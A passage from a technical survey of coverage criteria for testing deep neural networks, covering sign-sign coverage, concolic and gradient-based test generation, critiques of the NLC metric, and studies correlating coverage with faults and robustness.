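It uses the toy network from the first section, now with its second hidden layer. Call the neurons of the first hidden layer a₁, a₂ and a₃, and those of the second b₁, b₂ and b₃. For inputs x₁ and x₂, the sums in the first hidden layer are 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. The second hidden layer computes these sums from the first layer's outputs:

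b₁ = 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃

b₂ = 3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃

b₃ = −a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃

The two tests are (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). The last column below gives the amount by which each neuron moves b₁ between them:

| Neuron | Sum on (0.1, 0) | Sum on (0, −1) | Output | Weight into b₁ | Effect on b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.4 | −1 | 0.4 → 0 | 2 | −0.8 |
| a₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 → 2 | −7 | −14 |
| a₃ | −0.1 | −1 | 0 → 0 | 1 | 0 |

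Only a₁ changes sign in its layer. The sum of b₁ falls from 0.8 to −14, so b₁ also changes sign, and the tests cover the pair (a₁, b₁). But a₁ accounts for only 0.8 of the 14.8 drop. The other 14 comes from a₂, which counts as unchanged because its two values, 0 and 2, both have sign +1.

If a₂ had stayed at 0, switching a₁ off would have lowered b₁ to exactly 0, which still counts as on under the definition. If a₂ had been 2 in both tests, b₁ would have been negative in both, at −13.2 and −14. In either case, a₁ would not have changed the sign of b₁ on its own.

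The sign-sign example is a marginal case because it involves a sum of exactly zero. If a₂ had started slightly above 0 and stayed there, switching a₁ off would have taken b₁ just below zero. The sign-value example does not involve such a sum, and it is stronger evidence against the claim. Its tests are (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1), and the pair is (a₁, b₂). Neuron a₁ switches on, which by itself would raise b₂ by 0.9, but b₂ falls from 12 to 2.1 because a₂, which has a weight of 6, drops from 2 to 0.2. The criterion therefore attributes to a₁ a large change in the opposite direction to its own effect.

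The value-value example, with tests (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5), has a similar problem. The sum of b₃ falls from 8 to 2.7, and Sun and colleagues count its pairs with all three neurons of the previous layer as covered. But one of those neurons, a₂, is off and outputs 0 in both tests, so it cannot have contributed to the fall.

A Boolean condition has no magnitude, so once a tester holds b = 0 at "false", it can't change the decision. But a neuron held at "on" can still change its output from 0.002 to 2,000, and the next layer receives that number, not just its sign. Only neurons that are off in both tests have a fixed output. Masking MC/DC compensates for changes in other conditions by analysing the logic, but sign-sign coverage has no such step.

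The inputs (0.5, −0.1) and (0, −0.1) do show an independent effect of a₁ on b₁. Between them, a₁ goes from 1.9 to 0 and b₁ falls from 2.4 to −1.4, while a₂ stays at 0.2 and a₃ stays off. But these two tests earn the same credit under the criterion as the original two.

Requiring the other neurons to keep their values, not just their signs, would be an obvious repair, but this is often impossible after a narrow layer. For example, one of the networks that Sun and colleagues tested has a layer of 63 neurons that receives its input from a layer of 22. If 22 of the 63 are on and have linearly independent weight vectors, holding their values fixed also fixes all 22 outputs of the narrow layer, so no other neuron among the 63 can change.

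Sign-sign coverage is therefore better understood as a record of neuron pairs that switched together while the rest of the layer kept its on/off pattern. This is more than neuron coverage records but much less than MC/DC establishes for code.

### How many pairs there are

The network just mentioned is the first of ten digit recognisers on which Sun and colleagues tried the criteria. Its hidden layers have 67, 22 and 63 neurons, 152 in all. Neuron coverage therefore has 152 items to reach, but sign-sign coverage has

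67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860

pairs between adjacent hidden layers. The experiments seem to have included pairs with the ten output neurons as well, which would bring the total to 3,490. The tenth network has hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons. It has only about two and a half times as many neurons as the first, but eight times as many hidden pairs (22,852).

The measurement itself also takes a lot of computation, because a program has to compare tests with one another. Ren and colleagues estimate that doubling either the number of tests or the number of neurons doubles the work for neuron coverage but roughly quadruples it for sign-sign coverage. They left sign-sign coverage out of their 2026 evaluation of language models partly for this reason.

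Ordinary test images cover few of the pairs. Two photographs or digits usually differ in the signs of many neurons in a layer, while the criterion needs two inputs that differ in just one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured how sign-sign coverage grows with the number of MNIST digits in a test set:

| Network | 100 images | 800 images | 6,400 images |
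|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| LeNet-4 | 14.4% | 28.2% | 35.7% |
| LeNet-5 | 1.9% | 6.6% | 11.9% |

Usman and colleagues obtained between 5.8% and 44.2% for five networks on their full standard test sets.

This growth with size matters for an experiment that Sun and colleagues offered as evidence for their criterion. To test whether coverage reflects the variety of functions that a test set exercises, they used the ten digits to stand for ten functions. They measured coverage on all the test images of a 0, then on all the images of a 0 or a 1, and so on up to all ten digits. Neuron coverage exceeded 90% on the zeros alone, so it had little room to rise as they added the other nine digits. Sign-sign coverage rose roughly linearly with the number of digits, but reached only about 30% at most. They concluded that sign-sign coverage can quantify how many test inputs are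 meaningfully different.

But every new digit also added about a thousand images, and the figures from Li and colleagues suggest that more images would raise the score anyway. Usman and colleagues kept every test set at 800 images, drawn from between one and ten digits, and sign-sign coverage was 0% on every set. They used a different network and counted groups of neurons instead of single ones, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the straight line is weak evidence that sign-sign coverage measures variety. A fairer test would have compared 1,000 zeros with 1,000 mixed digits on the same ten networks.

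### Generating tests by linear programming

Natural images rarely form suitable pairs, so a tester who wants high coverage has to construct them. Sun and colleagues did this in two ways. The more exact one uses linear programming, a method for finding the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities.

A ReLU network as a whole is not linear. But once it is known which neurons are on and which are off, every sum becomes a linear function of the input. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure in most detail. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic", because the method alternates between running the network on actual inputs and solving equations about it. For sign-sign coverage it works like this:

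1. Run an existing test through the network and record which neurons are on.
2. Pick a decision neuron. Among its condition neurons, choose the one whose sum is closest to zero, since it should be the easiest to switch.
3. Write down the on/off pattern wanted from the new input. The condition and decision neurons switch, while the rest of the condition's layer and all the earlier layers stay as they were. Nothing else matters.
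4. Turn the pattern into inequalities, with a sum of zero or more for each neuron that should be on and a negative sum for each one that should be off.
5. Ask the solver for the input that satisfies them all with the smallest possible change to any one pixel.
6. If there is a solution, add it to the test suite. It covers the pair together with the test from step 1.

In the toy network, we can try to cover (a₁, b₁) starting from (0.1, 0). Switching a₁ off requires 4x₁ + x₂ < 0. Keeping a₂ on requires −2x₂ ≥ 0, and keeping a₃ off requires −x₁ + x₂ < 0. With a₁ and a₃ off, b₁ equals −7 × (−2x₂), or 14x₂, so switching it off requires x₂ < 0. The nearest solutions lie just beyond (0.02, −0.08). For example, (0.019, −0.081) satisfies all four inequalities and changes each coordinate by 0.081, whereas the published example changed one of them by 1.

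The solver was fast on small networks. For three of the ten digit recognisers, Sun and colleagues report average times between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds per call on a laptop, with calls for deeper layers taking longer. They also tried considering only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights for each decision neuron. In the first network, this shortcut would reduce the 2,860 hidden pairs to 850. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed within a few percentage points of the full version. The shortcut makes sense because a condition neuron with a tiny weight can hardly affect the decision, but a coverage criterion that required evidence of an effect would have excluded most such pairs without it.

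Sun and colleagues describe the method as guaranteed to return a pair of inputs whenever one exists. This holds only for the starting test and on/off pattern the tester has chosen. As the concolic paper acknowledges, many patterns in the earlier layers might produce the desired switch, but linear programming has to fix one in advance. If the solver fails, another starting test might still succeed. An engineer therefore cannot treat an uncovered neuron pair as unreachable, which makes it even harder to explain than an inactive neuron.

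### Generating tests by gradient search

Linear programming becomes too slow for networks with millions of neurons, and it does not work with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. For these cases Sun and colleagues used a search guided by the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input most affects the network's output:

1. Take an image from the data set and make an altered copy with the fast gradient sign method, a standard adversarial attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error.
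2. Check whether the original and the copy cover the chosen pair. If they do, stop.
3. If too many other neurons in the condition's layer have switched, move the copy back towards the original. If not, move it further away.
4. Adjust the size of the step and repeat from step 2, up to a fixed number of times. If the search fails, start again with another image.

This search is not guaranteed to succeed, because a suitable partner may not lie along the direction of the search. It also starts from an adversarial attack, so it should find many adversarial examples even if the coverage criterion contributes nothing. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used it to achieve more than 90% sign-sign coverage, and on average 84% of the generated tests were adversarial. They do not report how many adversarial examples the attack alone would have produced at the same distances, so readers cannot tell how much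 of the 84% is due to coverage.

### Results on ten digit recognisers

The main experiment used linear programming on the ten MNIST networks, which had between three and five hidden layers and were all at least 97% accurate. Sun and colleagues generated tests for each criterion and counted how many of the resulting test pairs were adversarial, meaning that the two images were close together but the network gave them different labels. The ranges across the ten networks were:

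| Criterion | Coverage achieved | Adversarial share of test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

The experiment shows that a program can reach high coverage on small networks. Sign-sign coverage was harder to achieve in deeper networks. It was at least 99.7% in the three networks with three hidden layers, but between 86.7% and 98.4% in the four networks with five.

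Value-value coverage is easier to achieve than the number of neuron pairs suggests. To save time, Sun and colleagues did not specify how much the condition neuron's value had to change. Two tests that meet the requirement for one pair therefore meet it for every pair with the same decision neuron. The first network's 2,860 hidden pairs amount to 85 separate requirements, one for each neuron in its second and third hidden layers. The same probably applies to value-sign coverage, which reached 100% on nine of the ten networks.

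Sun and colleagues took the adversarial examples as a sign that the criteria are useful for finding bugs, but their experiment had no control group to support this. The solver produces images very close to correctly classified ones, and some such images will fool a network however they are made. The experiment needed a comparison with an equal number of images altered by the same amounts but generated without a coverage goal. If 10% of those had also been adversarial, the coverage goal would have contributed nothing.

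They didn't compare suites with low and high coverage either. They noted that a few of their non-adversarial tests are enough for high neuron coverage, and considered this a weakness of neuron coverage. Sign-sign coverage may have a milder form of the same weakness. At least 81% of its test pairs were not adversarial, so if each test pair covered about one neuron pair, a suite without any adversarial examples could reach about 80% coverage.

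The concolic paper comes closest to comparing the criteria, because it used one tool, DeepConcolic, to generate tests for several of them. On MNIST, 13.93% of the tests generated for neuron coverage were adversarial, compared with 0.02% for sign-sign coverage. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.79% and 0.36%. The conditions differed, though, because the neuron coverage runs started from one image and the sign-sign runs from 1,000, and the tool targeted only some of the neurons for sign-sign coverage. Still, the results don't support the idea that the more demanding criterion leads to more adversarial examples. For sign-sign coverage on the same kind of digits, the adversarial share was 0.02% in this study and up to 18.9% in the other, so it seems to depend heavily on how the tests are generated.

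Sun and colleagues also proposed counting a network as robust if it has high coverage and a low share of adversarial tests. They tried this on two convolutional networks, with 14,208 and 1,536 hidden neurons. Sign-sign coverage was almost the same, at 99.7% and 100%, but only about 1.5% of the tests for the larger network were adversarial, against about 7% for the smaller one. The smaller network was also easier to fool with the fast gradient sign method. The adversarial share therefore ranked these two networks correctly, but this plain attack gave the same ranking without measuring coverage.

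### Feature maps and larger networks

Pairing individual neurons quickly becomes impractical in convolutional networks. In the larger of those two networks, the first convolutional layer has 20 filters and the second has 40. Each filter produces a feature map, the grid of its outputs at every position in the image. Each map has 576 neurons in the first layer and 64 in the second. Pairing every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the next would give more than 29 million pairs, many of them unconnected, while pairing whole maps gives 800.

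Sun and colleagues' definitions allow this because a condition or decision can be a set of neurons, which they call a feature. A set changes sign if every neuron in it does and keeps its sign if none does, so a set in which only some neurons switch does neither. Taken literally, this is a very strict requirement for a map of 576 neurons. Usman and colleagues used feature maps as the units when they measured large networks, and their low scores may partly reflect this choice.

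For VGG16, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, Sun and colleagues used single neurons as decisions and arbitrary sets of neurons as conditions. They sampled 2,000 pairs at random and generated tests with the gradient search. When the sets contained at most 0.1% of a layer's neurons, 10.5% of the tests were adversarial. With a limit of 1%, 14.6% were adversarial, but the images needed larger changes. The search can therefore run on a network of this size, but the results don't show how thoroughly it tested VGG16, because 2,000 random pairs are a tiny sample and Sun and colleagues report no coverage score for the network.

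They also used VGG16 to show how flexible the value-change rule is. If the rule requires the decision neuron to exceed its highest output on the training data, sign-value coverage includes the upper half of boundary coverage. Of the tests generated this way, 22.7% were adversarial, but the average change to the images was far larger than for sign-sign coverage. An image changed that much may no longer match its label, so a different classification is not necessarily an error.

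The developers of DeepConcolic later loosened the criterion in another way. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) reports that sign-sign coverage rises very slowly with each new test, and describes an option that lets the user choose what proportion of the condition neurons should switch together, instead of requiring exactly one to switch. This makes suitable pairs of tests easier to find. But if ten condition neurons switch at once, a tester cannot tell which of them changed the decision, and isolating a single condition was the reason for adapting MC/DC.

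## What formal analysis shows about the metrics

Researchers can prove some facts about coverage metrics from the definitions alone, such as that one metric is stricter than another or that a score never falls when a test is added. It is harder to draw conclusions about faults from these results.

### Stricter criteria

One criterion subsumes another if every test suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, MC/DC subsumes decision coverage because it requires tests in which changing a condition changes the decision, so the decision must be true in some tests and false in others. Sun and colleagues proved that sign-sign coverage subsumes neuron coverage (NC).

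A test suite that covers every neuron pair must also turn on every neuron in at least one test. Each neuron after the first hidden layer is the decision neuron in some pair, and two tests cover that pair only if they give the neuron different signs, so it must be on in one of them. The published proof treats the first hidden layer in the same way, with the network's inputs as conditions, although the paper defines no sign for an input. The result still holds because each first-layer neuron is a condition neuron in pairs with the second layer, and condition neurons must change sign too.

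This holds only for neuron coverage with a threshold of 0. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, a neuron whose sum moves from −0.1 to 0.1 has changed sign but would not count as covered.

Subsumption also concerns full coverage, which only two of Sun and colleagues' ten digit recognisers reached. Slightly lower coverage is sometimes enough to show that every neuron switched on at some point. In the first recogniser, a neuron that never switched on would leave at least 22 pairs uncovered, but only about ten were uncovered at 99.7% coverage, so there was no such neuron. The tenth recogniser had 86.7% coverage and more than 3,000 uncovered pairs. A neuron in its first layer that never switched on would account for only 55 of them, so the score is compatible with more than 50 of the 76 neurons in that layer staying off throughout.

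Pairs that no test can cover cause a further problem. Take the invented network from earlier, with readings x and y between 0 and 10:

n₁ = max(0, x), n₂ = max(0, y), n₃ = max(0, x − y)

n₄ = max(0, n₁ − n₃), n₅ = max(0, n₂ − n₁)

For readings in this range, the sums at n₁, n₂ and n₄ are never negative, so these neurons never change sign. Tests can therefore cover only one of the six pairs between the two layers, (n₃, n₅). Once they do, the proof guarantees only that n₃ and n₅ have been on.

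No suite can fully satisfy boundary coverage on this network, where the score cannot exceed 50%. Read literally, the definition therefore makes boundary coverage vacuously subsume every other criterion here, since no suite exists that could be a counterexample. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, cite a standard textbook by Ammann and Offutt for the view that impossible requirements are rare in ordinary code, but they are clearly not rare in ReLU networks.

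Sun and colleagues also proved that their value-based criteria subsume k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and the upper half of boundary coverage, but only if the developer writes the other metric's requirement into the rule for what counts as a significant change. In their main experiment with value-value coverage, they instead required the decision neuron's sum to grow at least fivefold. A rise from 1 to 5 meets that rule even if the neuron reached 10 in training, but the upper half of boundary coverage requires a value above the training maximum, so the proof does not apply to the criterion they tested.

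### Covering every on/off pattern

The strictest criterion in Sun and colleagues' ordering is safety coverage, which requires a test for every on/off pattern that the whole network can produce. It subsumes sign-sign coverage, at least for pairs that some two inputs can cover. Sign-sign coverage depends only on signs, so the tests in the suite with the same patterns as those two inputs also cover the pair.

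Sun and colleagues compare safety coverage with path coverage and describe full coverage as NP-hard, meaning that the running time of every known method grows extremely fast with problem size in the worst case. If the weight vectors of the 67 first-layer neurons in their first digit recogniser are linearly independent and pixels can take any value, inputs exist for all 2 to the power 67 activation patterns of that layer alone. Running one test for each pattern would take more than four million years at a million tests a second.

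Even this criterion would not guarantee that tests find a fault. Suppose the invented network is required to raise an alarm only when both readings exceed 5, but its output layer raises one when n₄ exceeds 3.5. For readings between 0 and 10, n₄ equals the smaller reading, so the alarm sounds when both exceed 3.5.

Apart from ties, the valid readings produce only two on/off patterns, one for x > y and one for y > x. Tests 1 and 2, with readings (9, 3) and (2, 6), cover both patterns, achieve 100% NC at a threshold of 0, and cover the only possible sign-sign pair. Both tests pass because the alarm correctly stays off. Test 3, with readings (4, 6), doesn't raise any of these scores, but it sets off a false alarm and exposes the fault.

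Tests that meet a stricter criterion can miss a fault that tests meeting only a weaker one find. Full strong activation coverage subsumes NC at a threshold of 0, because a neuron that exceeds its training maximum must be on. The inputs (22, 11) and (0, 11) push all five neurons above their maximum of 10, but the network handles both correctly, so they don't reveal the fault. Tests 1 and 3 satisfy only NC and do reveal it. Kim and colleagues write that no theory guarantees that a subsuming criterion detects more faults, and that experiments have not settled the question.

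### The assumption that makes coverage informative

A tester can run only a few of the possible inputs, so each test has to represent many others. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, describe the underlying assumption that inputs covering the same part of the code are homogeneous, meaning that either all of them trigger a failure or none do. If this were strictly true, one test per part would find every fault, but a tester would learn nothing about untried inputs from covering a part if the assumption were entirely false.

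In ordinary code, inputs that run the same line don't always pass or fail together. For example, a line that divides by x works for every value except 0. But a programmer wrote that line to treat all its inputs alike, so it is reasonable to expect that they will mostly pass or fail together, and this weaker tendency is enough to make coverage useful.

In the alarm example, n₄ outputs 3 on test 1 and 4 on test 3. Both values lie in the same quarter of n₄'s range, yet one test passes and the other fails. Finer sections would separate the two tests, but adversarial examples suggest that this would not work in general. An adversarial image may cover almost the same items as its original, even though the network gets only the original right.

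Yuan and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner method to attack three networks with altered copies of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. More than 98% of the attacks succeeded, but the altered copies did not measurably increase k-multisection coverage (k = 100) on any of the networks, because the ordinary training images had already reached every section that the copies reached. Dividing each neuron's range into more sections may not help, since *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports adversarial examples throughout even a finely divided coverage space.

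Boundary coverage rose by 1.8 to 5.0 percentage points. It also rose, by 1.1 to 3.3 points, when Yuan and colleagues used the same method to alter 1,000 test images without changing the networks' answers. Reaching a new region was therefore a sign that someone had altered the image, whether or not the network got it wrong.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues consider most adversarial inputs unrealistic, so a defender of coverage could argue that the assumption may still hold for natural inputs. No proof rules this out, and the alarm example shows only that the assumption can fail without an adversary. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) argue that a criterion should guarantee that tests exercise every part of a network's decision-making structure. They found that NC does not guarantee this, because corner-case behaviour could still appear after tests reach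 100% coverage.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage means the tests covered many features that the network learned in training, which may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. No neuron coverage metric can remove this limit. If no training image showed a runway under snow, the network may have no neuron that responds to snow, and a test suite without snow could reach full coverage. Code coverage also misses forgotten requirements, but aviation's requirements-based tests give engineers a separate chance to notice them.

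### Three properties of a coverage criterion

Kim and colleagues argue that any coverage criterion should have three properties. The score should never fall when a tester adds tests, and it should not depend on the order in which the tests run. It should also have a known maximum, so that developers can tell how much testing remains and when to stop. A known maximum matters most in certification, where one official purpose of structural coverage is to provide a shared stopping point.

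Metrics that count reached items have the first two properties automatically, because a later test cannot make an item unreached. Two metrics in the table work differently. Cluster coverage counts clusters of layer outputs, starting a new cluster whenever a layer's outputs are further than a set distance from all existing ones. The other metric, from *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers* (Piat, Fadili and Jurie, 2023), is designed for use during training and measures how evenly each neuron's outputs spread over a fixed range.

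| Metric | Never falls | Independent of order | Known maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, k-multisection, boundary, strong activation, top-k coverage | yes | yes | 100%, though often out of reach |
| Sign-sign coverage and its three variants | yes | yes | 100%, though often out of reach |
| Top-k patterns | yes | yes | none that anyone can calculate for a large network |
| Surprise coverage | yes | yes | 100%, once the tester has chosen an upper limit |
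| Cluster coverage | yes, during a run | no | none |
| Piat and colleagues' metric | no | yes | 0, for a perfectly even spread |
| NLC, by its formula | no | yes | none in practice |
| NLC, as its designers apply it | yes, during a run | no | none in practice |

Kim and colleagues found no earlier criterion that fails in the same way as NLC, but cluster coverage also depends on the order of the tests. Suppose a layer has one neuron, the distance threshold is 10, and three tests give outputs of 0, 6 and 12. In that order they form two clusters, because 12 is too far from 0. If the test with output 6 runs first, they form only one, because the other two outputs are both within 10 of it.

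### NLC and its eight requirements

Yuan and colleagues presented NLC, short for Neural Coverage, at a leading software engineering conference in 2023. They argued that even an "inactive" neuron can affect the result, unlike a program statement that never runs, and set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

1. It should describe each neuron's continuous output precisely, without cutting it into states such as on and off.
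2. It should reflect correlations between neurons.
3. It should analyse how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It should take account of density, meaning where outputs cluster and where they are rare.
5. It should be able to use knowledge from the training data.
6. It should work as a series of matrix operations, which modern hardware performs quickly.
7. It should be cheap to update when new tests arrive.
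8. It should preferably have no settings for the user to choose.

By their assessment, NLC meets all eight requirements, and none of twelve earlier metrics meets them all. None of the eight requires that the score never fall, that it be independent of the order of the tests, or that it have a maximum.

The calculation uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. For neurons i and j in the same layer, with outputs vᵢ and vⱼ,

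c(i, j) = average over the tests of (vᵢ − mean of vᵢ) × (vⱼ − mean of vⱼ)

When i and j are the same neuron, this is its variance. For a layer of m neurons, NLC adds up the sizes of all these numbers, ignoring minus signs, and divides by m²:

NLC of a layer = (sum of |c(i, j)| over all i and j) / m²

The score for the network is the sum over its layers. A high score means that outputs vary widely and that neurons vary together.

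Yuan and colleagues had good reason to want a better metric than counting. In one experiment they compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10,000 noisy copies of just 100 of them. On ResNet50, an image classifier, the real images raised k-multisection coverage (k = 100) by 8.5 percentage points over the training data, while the noisy copies raised it by 27.0. Their own metric, NLC, rose by 1.03 for the real images and 0.05 for the copies. Its score for a suite of 100,000 noisy copies fell between the two, as they thought it should, and the order was the same on every classifier they tried.

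They also used NLC to guide a program that repeatedly alters images and keeps the alterations that raise the score. On CIFAR-10, 8,716 of the 10,000 images it produced caused errors, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 for random alteration. On ImageNet, the figures were 9,975 and 6,448. Kim and colleagues, who criticize much else, call this part of the study properly designed.

### What Kim and colleagues found wrong with it

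The simplest objection to using variance as a coverage metric is that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The score falls even though the larger suite contains every original test and may be better.

If the neuron's outputs in this example cannot go beyond ±10, the highest possible variance is 100. The two extreme tests therefore already reach the maximum NLC score, and adding any test between them can only lower it. By contrast, k-multisection coverage with five sections over the same range would rise from 40% to 80% when the tester adds the two middle tests.

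The same thing happens with the invented network. Tests 1 and 2 together have an NLC of 8.67. Adding test 3, which exposes the false alarm, lowers it to 6.80. Adding test 4 instead, with readings of (13, 1) that the sensors may be unable to produce, raises it to 15.67.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, and they update the score only when a new input would raise the score. The score therefore depends on the order of the tests. If the ±10 tests run first, the score reaches 100 and the method ignores the ±5 tests. If the ±5 tests run first, the score rises from 25 to 62.5 and stops there. To measure the effect on real data, Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks and compared the highest and lowest scores. The gap was between 0.84% and 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and between 7.46% and 10.42% on ImageNet. A gap of 10% could determine whether a suite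 met a fixed target, so an authority would have to prescribe the order of the tests as well as the target.

NLC also sums over layers whose outputs differ greatly in size. In all of Kim and colleagues' measurements, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total. This is probably the output layer, since Yuan and colleagues' neuron counts for the 10-class and 1,000-class versions of each classifier differ by exactly 990. If so, NLC mostly measures how widely the network's final scores vary, which a tester could measure without looking at the hidden layers. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting each layer separately, which would avoid the problem, but then one suite may score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

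Adding up covariances loses information within a layer as well. Kim and colleagues give the example of two layers of three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first layer, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the second layer, the first and third neurons have a covariance of 2, and the second is independent of both. Both layers get the same NLC, 16/9. Kim and colleagues would prefer the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. They admit that using the determinant would not fix the main defects. The determinant would also be zero for any layer that has at least as many neurons as there are tests, or that has even one neuron whose output never changes.

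Kim and colleagues' objections to the experiments are less conclusive. They argue, correctly it seems, that Yuan and colleagues should not have assumed in advance which suites deserve more coverage, because a suite can be diverse, or good at finding faults, and still leave most ordinary cases untested. As a counterexample, Kim and colleagues planted defects in a network to make 101 mutants. The standard test images detected 44 of them, and images altered without changing the original network's answers detected 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such altered images would be the weaker suite. But they had altered only 1,000 of the 10,000 images, while Kim and colleagues appear to have altered the whole set, and a difference of two mutants is too small to show that either suite is better.

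Two of the five critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, created surprise coverage with Robert Feldt, whom the critics thank for his feedback. Surprise coverage did badly in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, and the critics present its buckets as the sound way to turn an unbounded measure into a criterion. They therefore have a stake in the argument, but this hardly affects the main objections, because anyone can check the ±10 example by hand and repeat the shuffling with the published code.

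### The defence of NLC

Yuan and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say they do not seek a maximum value for NLC, because nobody can yet eliminate a network's errors, and that developers should push the score as high as they can. In their view, network coverage is not simply analogous to code coverage, where a statement is either covered or not. They add that a maximum can mislead, because the CIFAR-10 training images alone bring one network to 100% NC at a threshold of 0.2. NC then cannot guide further tests, although much of the network's behaviour remains unexplored.

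This is a fair defence of NLC as a guide for programs that search for errors, where Kim and colleagues accept that it has some value. It poorly supports using NLC as a criterion for certification, because "as high as you can" gives developers and authorities no point at which to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that once the variance stops rising, the tests have generally explored nearly all of the behaviour, but in the ±10 example it stops rising after two tests.

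Kim and colleagues think that a continuous metric based on volume might never fall as tests are added and might not depend on their order, though it could take a lot of computation and be hard to interpret. The simplest version, the width of the range of a neuron's outputs, has both properties. It is 20 for the ±10 tests and stays at 20 after the ±5 tests are added, so the middle cases no longer lower the score, but they don't raise it either.

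### Questions that need experiments

Proofs can rule out a metric for a particular use, as the order effect probably rules out NLC as a pass mark. But proving that a metric has all the mathematical properties of a good criterion doesn't show that it is worth having. Even the number of test images has these properties if somebody sets a target for it, and so does NC.

Researchers don't yet know how often natural inputs that cover the same items fail together, and the answer depends on the network, the task and the kind of fault. Kim and colleagues expect that for most pairs of network criteria, neither subsumes the other, so they see no practical alternative to testing the criteria against many kinds of fault. Because no comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet, they recommend using planted defects for now. A survey from July 2025, *Coverage-Guided Testing for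 Deep Learning Models*, still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing among the field's open challenges.

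## Correlation studies: coverage, fault finding and robustness

A correlation study can test a coverage metric without any theory of why it should work. Researchers build many test suites, measure the coverage of each, count the faults each finds, and check whether suites with higher coverage find more. The result depends heavily on what they count as a fault.

### What counts as a fault

In ordinary software, a fault is a defect in the code, such as the B typed instead of A in the NASA tutorial's exercise, and a wrong output is a symptom of it. A trained network has no faulty line of code, so researchers have to count something other than code defects.

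Adversarial inputs are the easiest things to count. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) compared coverage with the share of a test suite that came from an attack program, whether or not each attack succeeded. They also compared it with the share of inputs, natural or adversarial, that the network got wrong.

A count of wrong answers can include many repeats of the same error. If one suite of handwritten digits produced 40 errors, all on slanted sevens, and another produced ten errors with five different causes, the developer would learn more about the network from the second. For this reason, Aghababaeyan and colleagues sorted similar errors into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. This is probably the closest of these definitions to a fault in code, where a single cause can make many tests fail.

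Mutants are another option, and Kim, Humbatova and colleagues used them in their critique of NLC. A mutant's defects are known exactly, but someone has to choose them, and they may not resemble the defects that arise in training. None of the correlation studies described here used mutants.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared coverage with the network's robustness instead of counting faults, so they addressed a different question from the other studies.

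### Rank correlation

Both Chen and colleagues and Aghababaeyan and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the suites and ignores the size of the differences between them. Rank n suites by coverage and again by faults, and let d be the difference between a suite's two ranks. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d² over all suites) / (n × (n² − 1))

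If five test suites rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by coverage and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 by faults found, four of them differ by one place. The squared differences sum to 4, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A coefficient of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means neither order helps to predict the other. Chen and colleagues call a coefficient below 0.4 weak, one from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and one from 0.7 to 0.9 strong.

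Dong and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. For the five suites above, eight of the ten pairs agree and two disagree, so the coefficient is 0.6. The two coefficients are therefore not directly comparable.

"Statistically significant" normally means that a coefficient at least this far from zero would turn up less than one time in twenty if there were no relation. With 500 suites, a coefficient of about 0.09 is enough, but with 60 it takes about 0.25.

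### Why suites must be the same size

A suite of 1,000 images will usually cover more neurons than a suite of 100, and it will also contain more images that the network gets wrong. Coverage and errors therefore rise together across suites of different sizes, even if coverage is unrelated to which images fail.

This was the weakness of the early experiments that measured coverage on a test set and then on the same set with adversarial images added. Chen and colleagues ran the missing comparison with k-multisection coverage, using ResNet-20 and CIFAR-10 images:

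| Test suite | k-multisection coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 natural images | 58.53% |
| the same, plus 5,000 more natural images | 64.50% |
| the same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 63.83% |

Adding natural images raised coverage slightly more than adding adversarial ones did. The increase came mostly from enlarging the suite, but without the natural images for comparison, it would have looked like evidence that the metric detects attacks. Chen and colleagues compared only suites of equal size in the rest of their study.

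### Suites with a varying share of adversarial inputs

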